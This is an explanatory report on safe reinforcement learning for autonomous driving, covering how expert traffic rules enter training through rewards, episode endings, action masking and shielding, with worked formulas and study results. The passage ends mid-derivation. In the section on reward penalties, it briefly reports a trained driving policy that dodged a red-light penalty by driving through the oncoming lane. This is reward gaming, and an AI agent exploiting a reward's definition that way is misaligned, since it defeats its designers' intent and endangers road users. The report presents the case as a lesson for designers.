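# Restricting a driving agent's actions with expert rules during reinforcement learning

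## Reinforcement learning for driving and the ways rules can enter it

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for what follows, without being shown the right answer. Over many attempts, it takes the actions that led to higher rewards more often. Researchers have used it to train programs to play board games, move robots and drive simulated cars. In driving, an action may be a lane change or a small turn of the steering wheel.

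Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and in driving some of the errors are crashes. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote that unconstrained exploration keeps such methods out of safety-critical work. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, still describe trial and error as fundamentally at odds with putting a car on the road. Engineers can write traffic rules or safety checks that stop the agent from carrying out certain actions while it trains, which this report calls restriction. Or they can move the training into a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time, and let the agent learn from its own mistakes.

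### A car on a three-lane highway

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020), an agent drives a car on a three-lane highway and has to reach a goal area further along. At each step it receives the *state*, a list of 16 numbers. Twelve are the distances and relative speeds of six surrounding vehicles within 150 metres (ahead and behind, in the car's own lane and on either side). The other four are the car's own speed and acceleration, and how far ahead and to the side the goal is. The agent responds with one of four *actions*, which together make up the action space: change left, change right, keep the lane, or hand over to a cruise controller verified in advance to be safe. The system uses the cruise controller only when no other action is safe.

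The traffic comes from recordings of German highways. The researchers replaced one vehicle in each recording with the agent and set that vehicle's final position as the goal. Each attempt to reach the goal, called an *episode*, lasts about 12.5 seconds, or less if the car gets there or hits something.

The *reward* at each step is a sum. Reaching the goal earns 100 points and a collision costs 100. Driving in the goal's lane earns 5, and progress along the road earns points in proportion to the distance gained. Following too closely costs 10 × (D/d − 1) points, where d is the actual gap and D the safe one:

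D = (u² − w²)/(2a) + u·t

Here u and w are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, a is the hardest possible braking (11.5 m/s²) and t is a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. A car doing 35 m/s behind one doing 30 m/s needs a gap of about 25 metres. At half that gap it loses 10 points per step, and at 5 metres it loses about 41.

A *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on the state. The goal of training is a policy with a high *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state under a given policy. For example, being in an open lane with the goal ahead has a higher value than being boxed in behind a braking lorry. *Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best, which is the agent's only way to discover that its estimates are wrong.

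### How two algorithms improve the policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The current policy drives for a while, and a learned estimate of each state's value serves as a baseline. If changing left turned out better than the baseline, the update makes it more likely in that situation, and if it turned out worse, the update makes it less likely. One lucky lane change could push the policy too far, so the algorithm computes the ratio between an action's new and old probability and stops rewarding changes beyond a set margin, typically 20%. For example, if the policy took a good action 10% of the time, the update rewards raising that to 12% but no further in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the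 best result gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82 and the version without it averaged −0.39. An optional bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out helps the policy keep exploring. PPO assumes that the actions it learns from were drawn by its own recent policy, so a safety system that replaces an action after the draw creates a mismatch between the policy and its training data.

Deep Q-learning, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) first applied to video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The network is called a deep Q-network, or DQN, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the best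 estimate available in the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ. If the episode has ended, the target is r alone. To explore, the agent takes a random action with some probability, which Mnih and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The algorithm also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, so it can learn from actions that the current policy would not choose. If rules forbid an action in s′, the maximum must exclude it, because otherwise the target could include the estimated value of an action that the car can never take there.

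Krasowski, Wang and Althoff compared PPO and DQN on the highway task before adding any safety layer. PPO reached the goal in 93.5% of test episodes and DQN in 89.7%. PPO also trained in half the time, partly because its implementation could run in parallel, and they continued with PPO.

### The cost of blind exploration

Suppose one random action in four ends the episode in a crash. The agent then completes a ten-decision episode with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 6%. It gathers plenty of experience of the first few decisions but little of the later ones, so a reward given at the tenth decision rarely appears in the data. If a rule check cut the risk to one action in a hundred, about 90% of episodes would run to the end.

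The one-in-four figure is only an illustration, and real risks vary from moment to moment. But untrained agents do behave erratically. At the start of training, the highway agents made about five lane changes per episode without a safety layer and about one with it. Both groups settled near 0.2, and the human drivers in the recordings made 0.1.

The waste only adds computing in a simulator, but it rules out reinforcement learning on a real road, at least in its plain form. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) note in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads.

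### Where a rule can act

Rules most often enter through the reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for infractions, straying across lane markings and getting close to obstacles among the reward terms that researchers use in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They set the weights by judgement. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), for example, subtracts 500 points for a collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal.

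An agent trained with a penalty for breaking a rule may still break it when doing so earns more reward than the penalty subtracts. Sisask and colleagues use a reward in which each waypoint adds 0.25 and running a red light subtracts at most 1. Ignoring discounting, running the light therefore increases the total reward if it lets the agent reach more than four extra waypoints. A penalty also applies only to violations as its designers defined them. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and the trained policy sometimes avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane. They inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that about 16% were of this kind. They attributed the rest to a mismatch between their definition of a violation and CARLA's.

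Designers can also end the episode when the agent breaks a rule, so that it loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. *CaRL* (2025) builds nearly the whole reward this way. The agent earns reward only for progress along its route, a collision or other major infraction ends the episode, and a lesser infraction such as speeding scales the reward down while it lasts. Designers therefore don't have to decide how large a crash penalty should be relative to the reward for a metre of progress. However, the strength of the deterrent depends on how much future reward the agent would lose. If the total reward for the rest of the drive is likely to be negative and there is no separate crash penalty, the agent does better by crashing.

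Restriction limits which actions the agent can take. Designers can remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses (action masking) or check the chosen action and replace or correct it if necessary (shielding). In the highway example, the rules remove a left lane change when the car is already in the leftmost lane, and any manoeuvre whose path could meet a space that another vehicle might physically reach. If no actions remain, the verified cruise controller takes over. Restriction is different from designing the initial action space. Sisask and colleagues replaced some of the sharpest steering angles with gentler ones because early agents could not keep the car aligned with the road, but the resulting set of actions is the same in every situation, whatever the traffic.

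Finally, engineers can leave training unchanged and check the trained planner's output. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PlusAI, a company that develops self-driving trucks, describes a learned planner that proposes several trajectories and a separate layer that screens them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck follows one. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends a similar division, with soft reward shaping during training and hard filters at execution. If that advice is right for driving, road safety alone does not justify restricting a simulated agent during training. The restriction would also have to speed up learning or produce a better final policy.

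Learning from scratch, as the term is used from here on, means training from the agent's own experience with no action forbidden and no human driving data. It rarely means training without rules. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in which copies of that policy drove all the other vehicles. They used no human data, yet their reward contains penalties for collisions, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration. (Sisask and colleagues find the paper's account of stop lines inconsistent.)

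The follow-up by Sisask and colleagues did not penalize crossing stop lines, because their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Their policy learned to stop when another vehicle was approaching and otherwise drove on. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they observed, there was nobody the car needed to yield to; in 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The penalty for collisions was therefore mostly enough to teach the policy to yield, but not to make it stop at empty junctions as the law requires. The relevant comparison is thus between forbidding an action and penalizing it.

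### Five quantities behind "faster" and "safer"

Claims that rules make training faster or safer conflate five measurements that can move in opposite directions. The highway experiment includes all five. It compared two kinds of network, each trained with and without the safety layer, on held-out recordings.

| Quantity | With safety layer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of experience | 1 million | 3 million |
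| Computing time for training | 16 times as much | baseline |
| Collisions during training | none | some |
| Test episodes with a collision | 0% and 0% | 0.8% and 1.3% |
| Test episodes reaching the goal | 75.4% and 87.5% | 97.1% and 95.0% |

The first two rows conflict because the safety layer has to generate and check trajectories for every possible action, while the plain agent needs only one. The safety layer improved sample efficiency, needing a third as many steps of experience for the same performance, but each training step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, a factor of 49, so training was much slower overall. A faster rule check would reduce the computing time but not the number of steps.

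Collisions during training matter greatly if the car is real and very little if it is simulated. Collisions at deployment, when learning has stopped and the policy is in use, matter in both cases. The policy and the safety layer achieved the zeros in the table together, so those zeros don't show how the policy would drive alone. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff also left out crashes that their car did not cause, such as a recorded vehicle running into its rear, because recorded traffic cannot react. Task success needs its own row because a car that never moves never causes a collision. Restricting the agents lowered their success rate by between 7 and 22 percentage points, depending on the network.

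### How strong the protection is

However a rule enters, it can be enforced more or less strictly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) expresses a safety requirement as a quantity c that should never rise above zero, such as the required gap minus the actual one. A *hard guarantee* keeps c at or below zero at every step. A *probabilistic guarantee* does so with at least a stated probability p. A *soft constraint* only discourages violations, through a penalty or a cap on the average total violation over a drive.

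Penalties and episode endings are soft constraints. They are convenient because they don't require a model of how traffic moves. The agent instead learns about danger by encountering it, so these constraints protect least at the start of training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) add in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a correctly written reward doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will be safe, particularly in situations unlike those it trained on.

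Probabilistic safety guarantees differ in the period they cover. Brunke and colleagues define the probability for each step, whereas *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to stay within the safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. If a car is safe with probability 0.99 at each step and lapses are independent, it stays safe through ten steps 90% of the time but through a hundred only 37% of the time.

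Restricting the agent's actions can provide a hard safety guarantee during training as well as at deployment, but only if the rule check uses a model that covers everything real traffic can do. In the highway example, this model consists largely of assumed physical limits on the other vehicles. If the limits are too wide, the predicted positions fill the road and leave the car little room to drive, but if they are too narrow, a real driver can end up outside the prediction and the guarantee no longer holds. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues point out that in practice many systems guarantee only legal safety, under which an unavoidable crash caused by another driver does not count as a failure.

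## How a traffic rule becomes a test of which actions are allowed

A rule check is a function that takes the present situation and a proposed action and returns a verdict of allowed or forbidden. The actions that pass make up the allowed set. There are too many situations to write down every verdict in advance. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* describes a scene with ten other vehicles and five lanes by 63 variables, such as positions, speeds and lane widths. With 20 possible values for each variable, that makes about 10⁸² situations. Experts therefore write a procedure that the car's computer runs whenever it needs a verdict. Some procedures only compare two numbers, while others compute everywhere the surrounding traffic could reach in the next few seconds.

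### Fixed bans and the three masks of a merging study

Niu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method*, trained a deep Q-network to drive an emergency vehicle along a simulated highway. The vehicle can hold its speed, accelerate, brake, or change lane to the left or right. The rule check rejects a right lane change from the rightmost lane and any acceleration beyond the maximum speed, 40 m/s. When it rejects an action, the vehicle takes the one with the next-highest estimated value. Rules like these need only a map and a speedometer. They take very little computation and involve no predictions that could be wrong.

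Simple rules can remove a large part of the action space. In Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, an action combines one of three lane choices, one of three directions at the next junction and one of seven accelerations, which makes 63 combinations. If there is no lane to the left, the rules remove 21 of them. They also remove turns that the junction doesn't permit and stop the agent from starting a new manoeuvre during a lane change. The researchers applied these rules to the comparison agent too, so their experiment measures only what the more computationally demanding checks add.

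Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, studied two roads that join at a known point. Five times a second the agent changes its acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s², or brakes hard at 4 m/s². Three masks remove some of these options:

- The mask for vehicle physics keeps ordinary acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s².
- The mask for traffic law enforces the speed limit, 15 or 20 m/s depending on the road. A merging car may exceed it within 100 metres of the merge point, because real drivers do.
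- The mask for safe distance limits acceleration according to the gap to the car in front.

An action stays in the allowed set only if none of the masks removes it. For the safe distance, Hu and colleagues use the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers follow each other:

greatest acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed limit, s the gap and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap s\* is the sum of a minimum s₀ (2 metres), the distance driven in a headway time T, and a term for closing speed; a and b are the limits on acceleration and braking. In one example, T is 1 second, δ is 4, and a and b are both 2 m/s². A car is doing 15 m/s behind one doing 10 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 20 m/s. If the gap is 50 metres, the car behind may accelerate at up to 0.35 m/s².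 If the gap is 30 metres, it has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder.

This mask accounts only for the vehicle ahead in the same lane. The policy must still handle conflicts with cars on the other road, which are what make merging difficult. Hu and colleagues applied the masks to all five decision methods they compared, and four still failed in 6% to 23% of the test scenarios.

### How large a gap is large enough

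German traffic law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To turn that into a test, an expert has to decide how hard cars brake (a) and how long the driver takes to react (t). Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use the safe-distance formula from their reward, D = (u² − w²)/(2a) + u·t. The following car, at speed u, travels u·t before its brakes act and another u²/(2a) before it stops. The leading car, at speed w, stops after w²/(2a), so the gap must be at least D, the difference between the two cars' stopping distances.

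Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s and the leader at 25 m/s. With the study's parameters, braking of 11.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds, the required gap is about 21.6 metres. The braking value comes from data on midsize cars such as the BMW 320i. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, consider 8 m/s² realistic for dry asphalt. With that value and a reaction time of one second, the required gap is about 47.2 metres. A car 30 metres behind its leader therefore passes the test only with the first pair of parameters. The longer reaction time accounts for 20.4 of the 25.6 metres between the two results.

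For a lane change, the check has to apply the same formula with the vehicle behind in the new lane as the follower. Changing lanes at 30 m/s in front of a car travelling at 40 m/s requires a gap of 43 metres, even with the more lenient parameters.

The formula also assumes that both vehicles brake equally well. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, drop this assumption and give each vehicle its own limit:

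D = u²/(2a₁) − w²/(2a₂) + u·t

The paper sets the car's own braking a₁ to 6 m/s² and its reaction time to 0.4 seconds, and assumes that the leader can brake harder. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s² and both cars are driving at 25 m/s, the required gap is about 31 metres. If both cars had the same braking limit, the braking terms would cancel and the required gap would be only 10 metres.

### Every place another vehicle could reach

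The gap formula deals with one leader that stays in its lane, but a car in the next lane may cut in. Set-based prediction covers that case too. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff apply it in four steps:

1. For each surrounding vehicle, compute every position it could occupy in each short interval of the next few seconds. The computation uses physical limits and some traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backwards.
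2. Plan a path for the proposed action. The planner generates many candidates that differ in duration, final speed and sideways offset, drops those the car can't physically follow, and keeps the best of the rest. A lane change takes two seconds.
3. Append an emergency stop at full braking to the end of the path.
4. Compare the space the car would fill with the space the others could fill, interval by interval. A single overlap makes the action forbidden.

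The appended stop, which the car never carries out, is there to show that the car could still stop safely after the manoeuvre.

The area that another vehicle could occupy grows quickly with time. If the vehicle can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in any direction, the value Orzechowski and colleagues use, it will be within a circle centred on the point it would have reached at constant velocity. The circle's radius is ½·10·t², which is 5 metres after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three, before adding the size of the vehicle. Assuming that other vehicles obey traffic rules makes the area smaller. Pek and colleagues assume that other vehicles stop accelerating once they reach a set speed and change only into lanes with the same direction of travel. If a vehicle breaks one of these rules, they drop the corresponding assumption for that vehicle.

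In one highway scene, the car drives at 23 m/s and a slower vehicle in the next lane could move into the car's lane. The stored escape plan is to swerve onto the hard shoulder, which avoids every position the slower vehicle could reach. Prediction, planning and verification together took 16 milliseconds.

The check has to be different at junctions, because the danger there comes from lanes that cross. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff find the zone where another vehicle's possible lanes meet the car's lane and compute the earliest time that vehicle could reach it. The check treats the zone as occupied from then on, so the car must either cross before that time or stay out.

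### Forecasts with a margin

Set-based prediction gives an improbable swerve the same weight as simply driving on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura instead forecast where each vehicle will probably be. Their car has to turn at a junction without signs, and it can wait or accelerate at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². They assume each vehicle keeps its present speed and surround the forecast with a margin that starts at 2 metres and grows with the square of time, at a rate fitted to past forecast errors. The check simulates all the vehicles until the turn is complete and forbids an acceleration if the margins overlap. If every acceleration is forbidden, the car waits.

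One reason to use a single forecast per vehicle is that it takes less computation. If two cars each have four possible actions at each step, ten steps allow 16¹⁰ combinations, about a trillion. With a single forecast per vehicle, the work grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles and steps.

The resulting guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous error. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity lies more than k standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k², whatever its distribution. Isele and colleagues halve this bound because only errors in one direction are dangerous, which is valid if errors in both directions are equally likely. A margin of three standard deviations then limits the risk to 5.6% per vehicle.

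Assuming that drivers try to avoid crashes gives a lower figure. Suppose the spread around the forecast is 5 metres, from 4 metres of deliberate control and 3 metres of random error (4² + 3² = 5²), and the margin is 15 metres. If the driver also moves 8 metres away from danger, random error would have to cover 23 metres, or 7.7 times its standard deviation, and the limit on the risk falls to about 0.9%. With five vehicles, the risks add up to at most 4.3%. The lower figure doesn't apply to a driver who isn't looking.

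### Rules about the order of events

A check can measure a gap at a single moment, but some rules concern a sequence. A car may enter a junction with a stop sign only after halting at the line, and its present position and speed don't show whether it has halted. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It combines statements that are true or false at each moment with operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). In this notation, Lin and colleagues write the safe-distance rule as

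G(a vehicle is ahead → the gap exceeds D)

They write the action "stop" as F G(the speed is near zero), meaning that the car eventually comes to a standstill and stays there.

An automaton turns such a formula into a test that a computer can run step by step. It consists of states joined by arrows, and its current state records only as much of the past as the rule needs. The stop-sign rule needs three states: "not yet stopped", "stopped" and "violated". The automaton moves to "stopped" when the car halts at the line, and to "violated" if the car enters the junction first. Before each decision, the rule check predicts what each action would make true, follows the matching arrow and forbids the action if the arrow leads to "violated". A rule with "eventually" also needs a deadline, because otherwise the car could put off complying forever. Lin and colleagues require compliance within their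 planning horizon, which is 2.5 seconds in the example below.

Translating traffic law into formulas is slow. The German regulations alone don't settle the details, so Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues also had to draw on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions for *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Junctions needed a separate set of formulas, which Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff  provided in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reported that no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules existed at the time.

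Rules that are each reasonable can also combine to forbid every action. Lin and colleagues filter suggestions from a language model rather than from a reinforcement learning policy, but the check works the same way for both. It computes all the states the car could reach while carrying out the action and obeying the rules, and it forbids the action if at some step no such state remains. In one scene, a car approached traffic lights at 7.7 m/s. Accelerating into the right-hand lane failed after 2.4 seconds, because the vehicle ahead could by then fill all the remaining space. Slowing down in the same lane passed the collision test but failed once the researchers added three traffic rules. The car was going too fast to restore the safe gap without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The fail-safe action, a stop, counts as a reason, so the car could still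 stop.

This method slightly overestimates the set of the car's own states, because the exact set is generally infeasible to compute. Overestimating is cautious for other vehicles but optimistic for the car's own options. An empty set still proves that the action is impossible, but if the set isn't empty, a planner has to find a drivable path, and there may not be one.

### Making sure an allowed action always remains

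Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead, makes a decision every 0.4 seconds and can brake at 8 m/s². A check that looks one step ahead only tests whether the next 8 metres are free. They are, so it allows the car to keep its speed. After that step, the car has 22 metres left but needs 25 to stop. The check allows the same action twice more, at 22 and at 14 metres. With 6 metres left, the car would travel 7.4 metres in the next step even under full braking, so the set of allowed actions is empty.

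For the guarantee to last, every allowed action must therefore lead to a state that also has an allowed action. More exactly, there must be a set K of collision-free states such that, from each state in K, at least one action keeps the car in K whatever the other vehicles do within the limits of the model. The check allows only actions that keep the car in K, so a car that starts in K never leaves it. In the lorry example, keeping the speed is allowed only at 33 metres or more, because the car then still has its 25 metres of braking distance after the step. At 30 metres it has to brake.

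Finding K exactly usually takes too much computation. Orzechowski and colleagues use the appended stop to prove by induction the same guarantee, that an allowed action always remains. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe plan. At each step, the planner searches for a path that begins with the intended motion and continues with a new fail-safe plan. If it finds one, the car drives the first part. Otherwise the car follows the old fail-safe plan, which the check has already verified against everything the other road users could do. The method forbids some actions that a full computation of K would allow.

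The fail-safe plan must end in a state the car can remain in indefinitely. In a city, this can often be a standstill in the car's own lane. Stopping in the middle of a junction is not acceptable, so Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff include a second fail-safe action, which is to accelerate out of the junction and then stop. On a highway, the plan can end with a verified cruise controller.

A gentler fail-safe stop also makes the check stricter. From 9 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 2.25 seconds, and in that time the circle around another vehicle's expected position grows to a radius of 25 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² takes half as long, and the radius reaches only 6 metres. The gentler stop is more comfortable on the rare occasions when the car needs it, but it rules out more manoeuvres.

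The induction holds only if the car starts in a safe state. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff removed recordings that did not start in one, as well as those in which another vehicle appeared close to the car during the first planning cycle, but such situations can't be excluded on a real road.

### When the model of traffic is wrong

An overcautious model can stop the car altogether. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff left one busy junction in Aachen out of their experiments because the car mostly stood still there. Their check ignored traffic lights and signs, so it had to allow for vehicles coming from every direction. Adding traffic rules to the model would help, because rules that bind other drivers exclude some of their movements and so leave the car more allowed actions, though rules that bind the car itself leave it fewer.

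Pek and colleagues use an overoptimistic model when they limit a pedestrian's acceleration to 0.6 m/s². Under this limit, someone walking at 1.4 m/s would reach at most 3.2 m/s after three seconds, so a person who breaks into a sprint could leave the predicted area. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff suggest comparing predictions with recorded behaviour to find such errors. A single recording outside the prediction proves that the limits are too narrow, but finding none is weaker evidence that they are wide enough, since the next driver may do something new.

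A check can also miss a vehicle that is hidden from view. Orzechowski and colleagues simulated a car approaching a T-junction at 9 m/s with a container blocking the view. When the check considered only visible vehicles, the car didn't slow down for 2.1 seconds, then detected another vehicle and braked as hard as it could, too late to avoid a crash unless the other driver reacted. In a second run, the researchers placed an imaginary vehicle at each edge of the visible area from which traffic with right of way could emerge, and the check allowed for it moving at any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit. The car slowed early and stopped in time. Even with no real vehicle behind the container, it would have had to slow to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to continue.

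Some checks deliberately ignore certain objects. The mask in *From Imitation to Exploration* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the planned path to avoid static obstacles and leaves moving ones to the policy. On a set of CARLA test routes, the car hit static objects 0.02 times per kilometre and other vehicles 0.37 times. It also ran 1.76 red lights per kilometre; the mask did not cover red lights, and the reward had no specific penalty for running them.

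### Legal safety

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines legal safety as never causing an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff likewise don't count a crash as their car's fault if it began with someone else's violation. Orzechowski and colleagues ignore hidden vehicles driving far above the speed limit.

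Pek and colleagues stop assuming that a driver will follow a rule once that driver has broken it, which reduces the danger from rule-breaking drivers but doesn't remove it. A driver who is about to cross into the wrong lane looks like any other until the crossing begins, and by then the car may have too little room to react. The check could assume from the start that anyone might break any rule, but then the areas where other drivers are predicted to be would grow, and the car would have fewer actions left.

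Lin and colleagues use the same term to mean that the car can't cause any violation of the traffic rules. A car that speeds along an empty road is legally safe under the accident-based definition but not under theirs.

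## How action masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses

After the rule check determines which actions are allowed, action masking restricts the policy to those actions. For example, a policy might change left with probability 0.5, keep its lane with probability 0.3 and change right with probability 0.2. If another car is alongside on the left, the rule check forbids changing left. The mask sets that action's probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.5, which gives 0.6 for keeping the lane and 0.4 for changing right. Keeping the lane is still 1.5 times as likely as changing right.

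In a neural network, the mask acts one step earlier. The last layer gives each action a score l, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

To mask an action, the program replaces its score with a large negative number before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses −10⁸ for a change into a lane that doesn't exist. Since exp(−10⁸) is practically zero, the softmax divides practically all the probability among the remaining actions. The paper uses a separate safety supervisor for other dangers.

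This method fails if the rule check forbids every action. Every score is then −10⁸, and because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, all the forbidden actions become equally likely. The program therefore needs a fallback for when no action is allowed, such as the verified cruise controller in the highway example.

### Q-masking and the learning target

With a mask, a car trained by deep Q-learning takes the allowed action with the highest estimated return, since there are no probabilities to rescale. Mukadam, Cosgun, Nakhaei and Fujimura proposed this for lane changes in a 2017 workshop paper, *Tactical Decision Making for Lane Changing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and called it Q-masking. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists this work among the early uses of deep reinforcement learning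 for lane changing. Niu and colleagues use a similar rule mask, which falls back on the action with the next-highest estimate.

Q-masking can also remove choices that are merely pointless. In *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019), the agent can choose to follow one of several cars, and sometimes there are fewer cars than choices. An earlier version gave a large negative reward for choosing a car that wasn't there. The agent quickly learned to avoid such choices, but with the mask it doesn't have to try them at all.

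The mask must also apply to the learning target, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), so that the maximum covers only allowed actions. Suppose the reward r is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the estimates in the next state are 8 for a forbidden action and 5 and 4 for the two allowed ones. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Without the mask, it would be 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is more than the car can expect to earn. The inflated estimate then becomes part of the target for the previous state, so the error spreads backwards. If the mask was on throughout training, the 8 is also a guess, because the agent has never taken that action and has no data to correct the estimate.

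Leaving the mask out of the target can make the policy worse even when every estimate is accurate, as a small example in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows. At a fork in the road, the left branch leads to a return of 3 through a forbidden state, or 1 by the only permitted route. The right branch leads to a return of 2. An agent that learns without the mask in the target correctly values the left branch at 3 and takes it, but the mask then blocks the forbidden state and the agent gets only 1. With the mask in the target, the agent values the left branch at 1 and goes right.

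In larger versions of this example, learning with the masked target took fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning with an infinite penalty for entering a forbidden state. The reduction was 25% with one misleading branch and up to 90% with ten. With the penalty, the agent has to learn about each forbidden state separately, whereas the mask removes them all before learning starts.

Kalweit and colleagues then trained lane-changing agents for the traffic simulator SUMO, all on the same 500,000 recorded steps of random driving. The agents had to keep safe gaps, stay right where there was room, and make at most two lane changes in ten seconds. The agent stayed in its first lane in all ten training runs when the mask was applied only as it chose an action. When the learning target was masked as well, the agent changed lanes, drove close to the desired speed and broke none of the rules.

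### What a mask does to the gradient

PPO is a policy gradient method, so it adjusts the scores of actions directly. To make an action more likely, the update raises its score and lowers the others. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) analyzes how a mask affects these updates.

In their example, four actions have equal scores, so each has probability 0.25. The agent draws the first action and receives a reward of 1. The update then changes the four scores in proportion to

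(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

If the third action is forbidden, the other three have probability 0.33 each and the update becomes

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The forbidden action's score contributes no gradient, because masking replaces it with a constant that doesn't depend on the network's parameters.

Huang and Ontañón also proved that the masked update is a valid policy gradient, meaning that on average it points towards a higher return for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is too, and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. The proof requires the update to use the same masked probabilities that the agent used to draw its action.

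They tested this with PPO on a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources. Each order first selects a unit on the map. Usually only two units are valid, so a random choice is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest. They compared correct masking with "naive" masking, which samples actions from the masked probabilities but updates with the unmasked ones, and with penalties of four sizes for invalid orders. They also trained agents with the mask and tested them without it. The table gives the final average return, and they counted the task as solved at a return of 40.

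| Map | Masking | Naive masking | Best penalty | Mask removed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The agents with a penalty mostly learned to avoid invalid orders, but on the larger maps they hardly ever found the resources. The largest penalty, 1 point per invalid order, did worst because it discouraged the agent from trying anything. A lane-changing agent with four actions doesn't face odds as low as 0.35%, so masking should help it much less. The result is more relevant to a planner that chooses among hundreds of combinations of lane, turn and acceleration.

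On the largest map, naive masking needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking, and each update changed the policy far more than in any other version. PPO's limit on the probability ratio is meant to prevent such large changes. These problems are easy to miss in the table, where naive masking earned the most reward on the smallest map.

### Whether masking leaves PPO unchanged

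Krasowski, Wang and Althoff argue in their highway paper that masking affects neither PPO's objective nor its gradient. They reason that the car takes only safe actions and the mask doesn't change the probabilities of those actions, so the probability ratio that PPO limits stays the same.

The mask does change those probabilities, though. To draw an action, the agent adds Gumbel-distributed random noise to the score of each safe action and picks the action with the highest total. This is mathematically the same as drawing from the rescaled probabilities. In the opening example, the car keeps its lane 60% of the time instead of 30%.

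Let Z be the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the allowed actions. Masking divides each allowed action's probability by Z, so

masked ratio = unmasked ratio × Z(old) / Z(new)

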